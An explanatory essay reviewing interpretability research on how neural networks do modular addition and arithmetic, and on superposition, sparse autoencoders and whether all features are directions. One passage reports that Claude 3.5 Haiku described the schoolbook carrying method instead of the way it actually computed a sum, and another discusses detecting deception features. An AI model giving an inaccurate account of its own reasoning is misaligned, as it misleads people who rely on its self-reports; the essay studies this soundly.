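Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two methods in small transformers that they trained on addition modulo 59. One is the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had already described. Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock, because it adds the angles of two numbers on a circle. They call the other method the Pizza. It works like this:

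1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. It averages the two points, which gives the point halfway between them. Seen from the centre, this midpoint lies at half the total angle or in exactly the opposite direction.
3. It doubles the angle of the midpoint. Both directions give the same result, which is the total angle.
4. It compares the result with the angle of every possible answer.

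Pairs of numbers with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoints closest to that line fill two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name.

The Clock method multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention heads can help with. The Pizza method only needs to add and take absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly equal to cos 2*t*. Ordinary units can do both operations easily.

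The Pizza algorithm can also compute 3 + 5 modulo 7. The points for 3 and 5 are (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975), so their midpoint is (−0.562, −0.271), at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the angle of the number 1. With the rough formula for doubling, the network would use 0.562 − 0.271 = 0.29 in place of the doubled angle's cosine and, from a similar formula, 0.38 in place of its sine. The answer 1 then scores 0.48, and the next-highest answer, 2, scores 0.31.

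The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at or near the centre, where its direction is hard to read. On a clock face with 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In general, the Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

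Clock score = cos(A + B − C)

Pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

A, B and C are again the angles of the two numbers and the possible answer. Four different sums give 1 modulo 7, and the table shows the Pizza's score for that answer. The Clock would score 1 at every frequency, for a total of 3.

| Sum | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
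| 0 + 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

On the circle for frequency 1, the numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so the right answer scores only 0.22. On the circle for frequency 2, they are close together, and the right answer scores 0.90. A network that uses several circles can therefore make up for the weak spots of each one.

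### How to tell them apart from the inside

Zhong and colleagues first compared two networks that got every sum right. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every token always had the same weight, which prevents the heads from multiplying anything.

*The Clock and the Pizza* used two measurements. Gradient symmetricity measures whether nudging the stored values for *a* and for *b* changes the scores in the same way. The Pizza adds the two points before doing anything else, so the responses should match. In the Clock, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*, so in general the responses should differ. Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the right answer's score is unrelated to the distance between *a* and *b*. A low value suggests the Pizza.

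| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

With all but one circle removed, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely for certain distances between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for 99% of the variation in a single circle's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

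Changing the attention rate moves networks from one method to the other. The transformer has normal attention at a rate of 1, fixed attention at 0, and a blend of the two in between. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with randomly chosen rates. Those with low rates mostly used the Pizza and those with high rates mostly used the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks, probably because extra width helps the ordinary units more than it helps the attention heads. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

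But neither method covers most of the networks. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and some of these also got every sum right. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks for later.

### One algorithm or two?

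Two years later, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the difference between the Clock and the Pizza is much less important than it looks. They describe both as versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The Chinese remainder theorem lets us recover a number exactly from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. This method needs a modulus that splits into factors, as 91 = 7 × 13 does, so it doesn't work for prime moduli such as 59 and 113. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version instead. The circle at one frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on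 that circle, and only the right answer scores well on every circle.

This explains why a few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that *m* randomly chosen frequencies will, with probability at least ρ, give the right answer a lead of more than δ*m* over every wrong one if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. If we ask for a 90% chance and set δ to 0.1, a network needs five frequencies for 59 numbers and only 13 for a million. The proof assumes that the scores are sums of cosines, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

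Most of their evidence concerns individual units. They trained networks with and without attention, with one to four layers, and replaced the inputs to each unit with simple waves in *a* and *b*. The networks still got every sum right over a wide range of training settings, although in the later layers of transformers the replacements also had to include waves in the sum *a* + *b*. For addition modulo 66, which is not prime, every type of network favoured frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. Frequency 11, for example, groups the 66 numbers by their remainder after division by 6. That preference would be hard to explain if the resemblance to the theorem were a coincidence.

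McCracken and colleagues accept that networks can carry out this procedure in different ways. They compare it to a method for searching a graph, which a programmer can implement with different data structures. Their appendix places the shared procedure at Marr's computational level, which leaves room for several algorithms at the level below.

In December 2025, some of the same researchers made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both types of transformer do nearly the same thing even at the finer level, and that the Clock does not arise in practice. The input to each unit is approximately a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and each wave has an offset that determines where it peaks. They prove that only two arrangements are likely:

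- If the two offsets are equal in every unit, the units together receive only two numbers, cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B. Apart from a factor of two, these are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint.
- If the offsets are unrelated, the units receive all four coordinates of the two points.

The units do not receive the finished angle A + B in either case, although the Clock's attention heads should have supplied it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined groups of units that share a frequency in the example networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the units of both types of transformer also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together. The four-coordinate arrangement appeared in a third design,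 which has no attention and receives the two numbers side by side.

The claim that the two transformers are equivalent is slightly overstated. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the measurements of Zhong and colleagues on all their networks and calculated how much the results differed between each pair of designs. On distance irrelevance, the two transformers differed by only 0.21, compared with 1.25 for the most dissimilar designs. On gradient symmetricity, they differed by 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.35. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report in their appendix that a few units in the ordinary transformer respond partly to the combined angle. The Clock and the Pizza therefore seem to be tendencies that networks show to different degrees, with ordinary transformers closer to the Pizza than Zhong and colleagues believed.

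Whether two of these networks do the same thing thus depends on how closely one looks:

| Level of description | Are the networks the same? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes |
| The general procedure of combining clues from several circles | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How the two points on a circle combine | Partly, and researchers disagree about how much |
| Which frequencies the network uses | Often not, even if only the random starting weights differ |
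| The individual weights | No |

The right row of this table depends on the reader's purpose. The answers are enough for someone who only wants correct sums, but predicting which sums will fail after part of the network breaks requires knowing how the network combines the points, since only the Pizza algorithm does badly on numbers at opposite sides of a circle.

If McCracken and colleagues are right, training on modular addition leads very different networks to the same general procedure, so the data and a low loss almost determine it. That would also give some support to the case for compression. But nobody derived the procedure from the data and the loss. Researchers found it by examining the units, after several years of describing the same networks in conflicting ways.

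### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how the models add, even when studying the same ones.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", using the four basic operations. To find which parts of a model mattered, they used activation patching. They ran the model on one problem, replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem, and measured how the answer changed.

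In the smaller Llama model's circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where ordinary units in the second half of the network then produce the answer. With everything else replaced by average activations, this circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. Only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were important for any one operation.

Many of these units follow narrow rules, which the researchers call heuristics. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, for example. The rules can determine an answer only in combination. If one rule raises the scores of answers in the 80s and another raises the scores of answers that end in 3, both raise the score of 83. A computer program sorted 91% of the important units into types like these, counting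 a unit as a match if it overlapped enough with the expected pattern.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where that type's rule applies, and fell less on other problems. The models still solved many of the affected problems, partly because other rules supported the same answer. Then, for each problem, the researchers switched off units from several of the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units from rules that didn't apply.

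They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. The models' mistakes fit this account only loosely. On problems the smaller Llama model got wrong, slightly more rules applied than on problems it got right, but they supported the correct answer slightly less. The researchers also chose the types of rule after looking at the patterns, so the 91% measures how well the units fit categories that people find natural.

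Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. Their representations of numbers combined a straight line, which gives the approximate size, with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. For instance, 47 is at position 7 on the circle of 10 and at position 1, with the other odd numbers, on the circle of 2. A line and one circle make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the researchers also call the version with four circles a helix.

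To check whether the model uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the wrong sum, replaced its activations for one number with a reconstruction of the right activations, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the best result across all layers.

| What they put into the network | Rise in the score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The actual activations | 8.34 |
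| The helix, described by nine numbers | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A smooth curve with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activations and did better than the nine directions that capture most of the variation. It did worse than those directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

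Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position.
2. The ordinary units in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum.
3. The units in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect. The model still solved 80% of the problems with only 1% of the ordinary units active and the rest fixed at their averages. Replacing the real inputs to those units with formulas based on the helices preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

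"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls this procedure the Clock, but it does not establish how the model combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum. The paper suggests that the model uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but reports being unable to isolate that step. Because this step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, the evidence that the model represents numbers on circles is stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that was best at addition.

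The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If a unit responds to sums that end in 3, Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about the result, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading one position on the circle of 10. Both descriptions may be true of the same unit in GPT-J, which raises the question of how to choose between several valid explanations of one network. The studies disagree over whether the rules belong to one coordinated procedure. For addition of small numbers, the helix experiments are good evidence that they do, because nine numbers can replace a representation with thousands of dimensions. The case for a loose collection of rules is stronger for arithmetic as a whole, because about 45% of the important units for each operation matter only for that operation.

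In 2025, Anthropic traced how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. Its researchers diagrammed the intermediate steps between a prompt and the response, then changed the activations to check whether the steps had the expected effect. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum and the other computes its last digit, 5, which together give 95. This resembles the combination of a line and a circle of 10 in the smaller models. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short news summary of the research, cautions that such methods capture only part of a model's computation.

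When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, the reply described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This is a good prediction of what a person would write, but it is not how the model had calculated the answer. The training objective of predicting human text therefore explains the model's description of its arithmetic reasonably well, but explains hardly anything about how it does the arithmetic.

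These models are old and far less capable than those of 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newest of them, from October 2024. Newer models may add differently. How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. The Llama, Pythia and GPT-J models in these studies treat a number such as 47 as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model that reads each digit separately, such as Gemma 2, needs further steps to combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that analyzing such models might lead to different conclusions.

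### The same picture drawn in two ways

In all these cases, the outputs may not be quite the same. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made the comparison easier by studying small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a position as input and outputs the brightness or colour at that position. Some of the networks came from an open-ended evolutionary search, in which pictures changed through many small modifications. Others learned to reproduce the same pictures through ordinary gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the networks were organised very differently inside.

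Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. One calculates half of the face and mirrors it, while the other calculates each half separately and happens to get them equal. Changing one weight would alter both eyes in the first network but only one in the second, because the first network's calculation uses the symmetry, while the second network's symmetry is only in its output.

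Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind a fractured entangled representation. Information that belongs together is split into separate, partly redundant pieces (fractured), and pieces that should be independent affect one another (entangled). They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, even when the outputs are very good. The evolved networks were mostly free of the problem.

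Generating a single picture is very different from modeling language, and Kumar and colleagues present the wider claim as a hypothesis. Still, their comparison shows that a network can produce a perfect output without being well organized internally. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more generally that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still disagree after an intervention in the process that generates the data.

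### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses in the early 1600s, and his description predicts their positions well. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts give nearly the same positions for a planet that orbits the Sun undisturbed, but Newton's also covers falling apples, tides and spacecraft.

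In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets to find out which kind of account it learns. They then used a test they call an inductive bias probe, which gives the network a small amount of data about a new task and examines how it extrapolates. If the network had learned something like Newton's mechanics, it should have been able to work out the forces on planets from a few examples.

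The transformer predicted orbits very accurately but did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge in the network's representations even with 20 billion training tokens and a network about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and that the reason was still unclear.

Calling the transformer's solution wrong would be unfair, because nobody had trained it to predict forces and it may have found a good way to continue an orbit. But Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better results on such probes did better after further training on tasks that depend on the same underlying model of the world. The difference therefore matters in practice, although it hardly shows in the original predictions.

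### Fuller measures of compression

A defender of compression can reply that the argument from equal prediction relies only on code length, the weakest measure, and leaves out the bits needed to describe the networks themselves. Also, if two networks ever behave differently, their code lengths must differ on some inputs. This reply works better in some cases than in others.

Testing on new inputs cannot distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because addition modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums and both networks get all of them right. Their code lengths may still differ, since Zhong and colleagues matched the networks on accuracy, not on loss. In the example with seven numbers and three frequencies, the Pizza formula gives the right answer for 3 + 5 a probability of about 54%, which takes 0.88 bits to encode, compared with 0.24 bits for the Clock. But a network can reduce either code length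 by making all its scores larger. If the scores are ten times as large, each method needs less than a millionth of a bit, so a total close to zero does not show which method produced it.

The length of a description of the weights might distinguish the networks better. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the stored numbers to their six most important directions, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network got 91.4%. The Clock network could therefore have had a shorter description at that point. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because the paper also gives an accuracy of 99.7% for the Pizza network's three main circles. Even a reliable gap would only show which network has the shorter description. A researcher would still have to examine the networks' internal workings to find out that one of them averages points.

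Description length also does not distinguish between two networks that use the same method at different frequencies, but this does no harm, because a good description of the algorithm ignores that difference too. When the modulus is prime, renaming the numbers can turn one frequency into any other, so a single circle at frequency 2 and one at frequency 9 are the same solution with different labels.

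Code length is good at distinguishing rules of thumb from a real algorithm in language models. GPT-J got almost a fifth of the two-digit sums wrong, whereas a correct procedure for addition makes no errors. On a test with enough sums, those errors would increase the code length, so the difference could be detected without examining the network's internals. Code length would be less useful for choosing between the bag of heuristics and the helix as accounts of GPT-J, because both describe the same network with the same outputs.

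The reply should apply best to the picture-drawing networks. If a fractured network contains redundant pieces, it should take more bits to describe, because compressors remove redundancy. This is plausible, but it depends on a compressor that can detect two differently scrambled copies of the same calculation. The methods that DeMoss and colleagues used on modular arithmetic detect repeated values and simple patterns in tables of weights, and might miss such copies. Entanglement is an even harder case, because a compact network could also use the same weights for several things that should be independent.

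With the planets, a fuller measure of compression clearly works. The probe resembles Sutskever's two files, with orbits as X and forces as Y. A network that had learned Newton's law would need few examples of Y to predict the rest, so a prequential code for the forces would be short. The transformer would need a longer code, and the difference in length would measure what it had failed to learn about forces. However, Vafa and colleagues could run this test only because they already knew Newton's law and could choose forces as the second file. For a network trained on language, nobody has a complete list of second files to try. A long code for one of them would show that the network lacks particular knowledge, but not what it uses instead.

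## Weak and strong claims about features, 2024 to 2026

A complete list of the features a network represents would help explain how it makes its predictions, and interpretability researchers have tried to compile such lists. Most of these researchers accept that networks store some features as directions in activation space. A list of directions would describe a network only if the network stored all or nearly all of its features that way, which is a much stronger claim.

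### Features as directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activations are the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Suppose a layer has two units, French text has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and questions have the direction (0.8, −0.6). If both features have strength 1, a question in French produces the activations (1.4, 0.2). A unit in the next layer with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 computes 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, which is the strength of the French feature. The result would be the same for French text that isn't a question, because the two directions are at right angles.

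Only this last step has to be linear. The network may need a complicated calculation over several layers to work out that a text is in French.

Elhage and colleagues expected networks to tend to use this format because most of their computation consists of multiplying and adding, so the next layer can pick out a feature in one step. The scrambled code for robins and trout, by contrast, took an extra layer to undo. Earlier evidence came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". But such arithmetic works inconsistently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

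### Superposition

A layer with 1,000 units can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably represents far more properties of text than that. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which each active feature makes some others look slightly active too.

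The simplest case stores two features, *x* and *y*, in a single number. Each feature is either absent (0) or has a strength between 0 and 1. The network stores *x* − *y* and decodes a positive result as *x* and a negative one as *y*. If *x* is 0.8 and *y* is absent, it recovers both exactly. If *x* is 0.8 and *y* is 0.5, it stores 0.3 and decodes this as *x* = 0.3 and *y* = 0, so both values are off by 0.5. The method therefore works well only if the two features are rarely active together. The table compares its average squared error with that of storing *x* alone and always using the average for *y*, assuming that the features are independent and all strengths are equally likely.

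| Chance that each feature is active | Store *x* only | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to do this by themselves. In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 feature values into five numbers and reconstruct all 20. Each feature was 0.7 times as important to the loss as the one before. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with ReLU at its output did the same when all the features were always active. As the researchers made the features sparser, meaning more often absent, the ReLU network began to store more of them. At first it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the example, and later in more complicated shapes. The results were similar with 80 features and 20 numbers.

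Superposition is a form of lossy compression. Because most features are rare, a network can fit more of them into the same space, with some errors. Anyone who thinks of networks as compressors should therefore expect superposition. But it also makes networks harder to interpret, because a single unit contributes to the directions of many unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. They also caution that it is very unclear how far their results from small networks apply to real ones.

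### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it might be possible to recover that set from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It calculates a score for every direction in the dictionary, sets the negative scores to zero and adds up the remaining directions, each multiplied by its score. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give its usual loss:

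loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × number of directions in use

The number λ determines how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Suppose it could rebuild some activations from 20 directions with an error of 1, or from five directions with an error of 3. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 3 and 3.5, so it does better with 20 directions. If λ is 0.2, the losses are 5 and 4, so it does better with five. The activations don't determine the right λ, and some researchers choose the dictionary by description length instead.

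In an early result described by Lee and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on a small language model, Pythia-70M, found directions with recognisable meanings, such as words beginning with "w". In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in their commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it shifted the model's output towards the bridge. They also found directions for security flaws in computer code, flattery and deception. The researchers had not specified any of these features in advance. Larger dictionaries contained more features, so it was natural to hope that a large enough one would contain them all, and that researchers could then check each feature for danger.

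### The two claims

In August 2024, Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, published an essay called *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He pointed out that the phrase "networks represent features as directions" can mean two things:

- The weak feature claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are represented as directions in its activation space.
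- The strong feature claim is that all or nearly all of them are.

Smith considered the weak claim well supported and the strong claim probably false. He added that the plan to list every feature also assumes that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. For example, a network might have a direction that counts how often it has repeated some internal step. Such a direction would be hard to recognise from the network's inputs and outputs, and would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure.

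Smith's simplest argument is that finding many features stored as directions doesn't show that the rest are stored the same way. A sparse autoencoder can only return directions, so it would return them even if the network also represented things differently. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve this, since in the extreme case it could have one entry for every example. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A large dictionary might instead contain nine entries, such as "red circle" and "blue square", which list the combinations without showing how the network composes them. The usual loss even favours this, because each picture then uses one direction instead of two. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the dictionary would need 10,000 entries instead of 200.

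Another argument against the strong claim is that naming a feature does not explain how the network computes it. Suppose we say that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature. That feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, which would require a very different mechanism. If we explain the mechanism by pointing to further features, we then have to explain how the network computes those. The explanation must end in a process that works without relying on another representation. A defender of the strong claim can reasonably reply that circuits carry out this process, and that features are only the quantities they pass along. But the defender then has to accept that a list of features without the circuits would not explain the computation.

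Smith's last argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it encodes the rule, as a cell in a spreadsheet encodes a number. It represents the rule tacitly if it acts in accordance with the rule but no part of it encodes it. For example, a chess player may never look up how knights move, because a collection of habits and mechanisms produces legal knight moves.

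The chess program AlphaZero is a clearer case. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. If it ranks one move above another because the search led to better positions 200 moves later, the ranking must be recorded somewhere, but the reasons for it, which are spread over the whole search, may not be. A list of everything AlphaZero explicitly represents could therefore leave out why it chose the move.

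AlphaZero's search is a separate program that calls the network, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights. The example shows that tacit representation is possible, but not that it is common in language models. Tacit representation matters most for properties such as having a goal. Smith notes that many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside them represents that aim.

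Sparse autoencoders can still be useful. Finding one direction that affects a model's deceptive answers is good evidence that the model represents deception. But unless the strong claim holds, researchers who find no such direction cannot conclude that the model will not deceive. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that researchers had moved away from the strong claim, that he should have been more confident, and that a better title would have called the claim wrong.

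The strong claim, that nearly every feature is a direction, would have helped the case for understanding networks through compression. A sparse autoencoder is a compression method, and if the strong claim were true, a good enough autoencoder could recover almost everything a network represents. If only the weak claim is true, the autoencoder recovers an unknown share of what the network represents.

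### Directions that steer, and concepts that don't

The best evidence for the weak claim comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a network's activations and observe how its output changes. If the output changes as expected, the network both contains the information and responds to it. Lee and colleagues list successful cases, including sentiment, refusal and political leaning. Other studies have found that weighted sums of activations can recover the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books.

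What researchers find in a network can depend on how they define a feature. Lee and colleagues describe work on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers tried to read off whether each disc was black or white, they were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When they instead tried to read off whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, they were right 99% of the time in one of the middle layers. The network stored the board position linearly, with each disc represented as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

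Frequency also matters. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but none for companies and their chief executives, which occur together less often.

Steering also often fails. In a comment on Smith's essay, a researcher who had tested steering on a large scale reported that it did not work well for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence against the strong claim. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer-based language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. However, an attempt at steering may fail because the network does not represent the concept as a direction, or because the researchers used the wrong direction.

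The problem with the weak claim is that hardly any result could refute it. If one feature turns out not to be a direction, another may be, and new models keep appearing. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should make claims that others can test, each about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

### Days on a circle

Engels and colleagues found an exception to the simplest version of the strong claim. They grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by similarity and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

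Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional feature as irreducible only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a circle don't meet either condition for a split. They don't vary independently, since one must be zero when the other is at its maximum, and they can be active together.

To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems with days and 125 of 144 with months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then moved a model's representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing all the layer's activations with those for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle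 but solved only eight of the problems with days, so representing days this way is not enough to calculate with them.

A sparse autoencoder describes such a circle poorly. Two directions would be enough to span it, but most days would then use both. The penalty for using more directions at once encourages the autoencoder to learn many directions around the circle instead. Its dictionary might therefore list Monday and Tuesday as separate entries and leave out their order, which is needed to explain how the network adds days.

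Defenders of the strong claim can broaden it to include planes and other flat, low-dimensional parts of activation space. Engels and colleagues consider their circles linear in this wider sense. This preserves much of the claim, but researchers would then have to discover each feature's shape as well as its location. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses them.

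It is also uncertain whether the models treat the circle as continuous. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, which suggests that positions between two days represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026). Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. When they shifted the activations halfway to the next day, the time the model predicted for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

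When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output changed in seven steps. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and stress that this does not make the circle spurious. There are only seven weekdays, so continuous properties such as colour may work differently. They also cite research showing that a model can arrange concepts in a circle without using the circle to calculate. For weekdays, the interventions by Engels and colleagues are evidence that the circle does affect the answers.

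Identifying one of seven equally likely days of the week takes about 2.8 bits, whether a network represents the days on a circle, on a line or along seven separate directions. The number of bits therefore doesn't show which arrangement the network uses.

### Which animal is on top

A list of features can also omit how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a network simply adds the directions for "duck" and "capybara", it gets the same activations for a capybara perched on a duck.

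A network could avoid this by transforming the two directions with separate weights before adding them, one set for the animal on top and another for the animal below. Each animal would then have two directions, one for each role. A sparse autoencoder would probably list them as unrelated features, so a thousand animals would take up two thousand entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

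Echo features might explain some failures of steering. Suppose a network uses one direction to record whether the current word is toxic and another to record whether the previous word was. A researcher might find that the direction for the previous word predicts toxic output well and remove it, even though the network relies mainly on the direction for the current word. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a hypothetical and say it is an open question whether real networks work this way.

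### Storing features and reading them

Even if every feature has a direction, the next layer may not be able to read them all. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two requirements that researchers often treat as one. A network represents features linearly if its activations are a sum of their directions. The features are linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activations can recover the strength of each one.

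Let *m* be the total number of features and *k* the largest number that can be active at once. If any method of reading is allowed, the number of units needed grows roughly as

*k* log(*m*/*k*).

This is a known result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from a few measurements. The receiver has to search for a combination of features that fits the activations, which is much more work than computing a weighted sum. For linear reading, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of units proportional to

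*k*² log *m*

is enough, and that no arrangement can do better than roughly (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). The table gives the values of these formulas with natural logarithms, ignoring constant factors.

| Features in total | Active at once | Any reading method | Enough for linear reading | Lower limit for linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 5,500 | 1,400 |
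| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 2,100 | 800 |

Storing a thousand times as many features makes little difference to the number of units needed. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the number of units guaranteed to be enough for linear reading, but doesn't quite double the number for other methods. Linear reading needs so many more because of interference. When the next layer reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature. With ten active, each overlap has to be about a tenth of the allowable error. The overlap between random directions shrinks only with the square root of the number of units, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many units.

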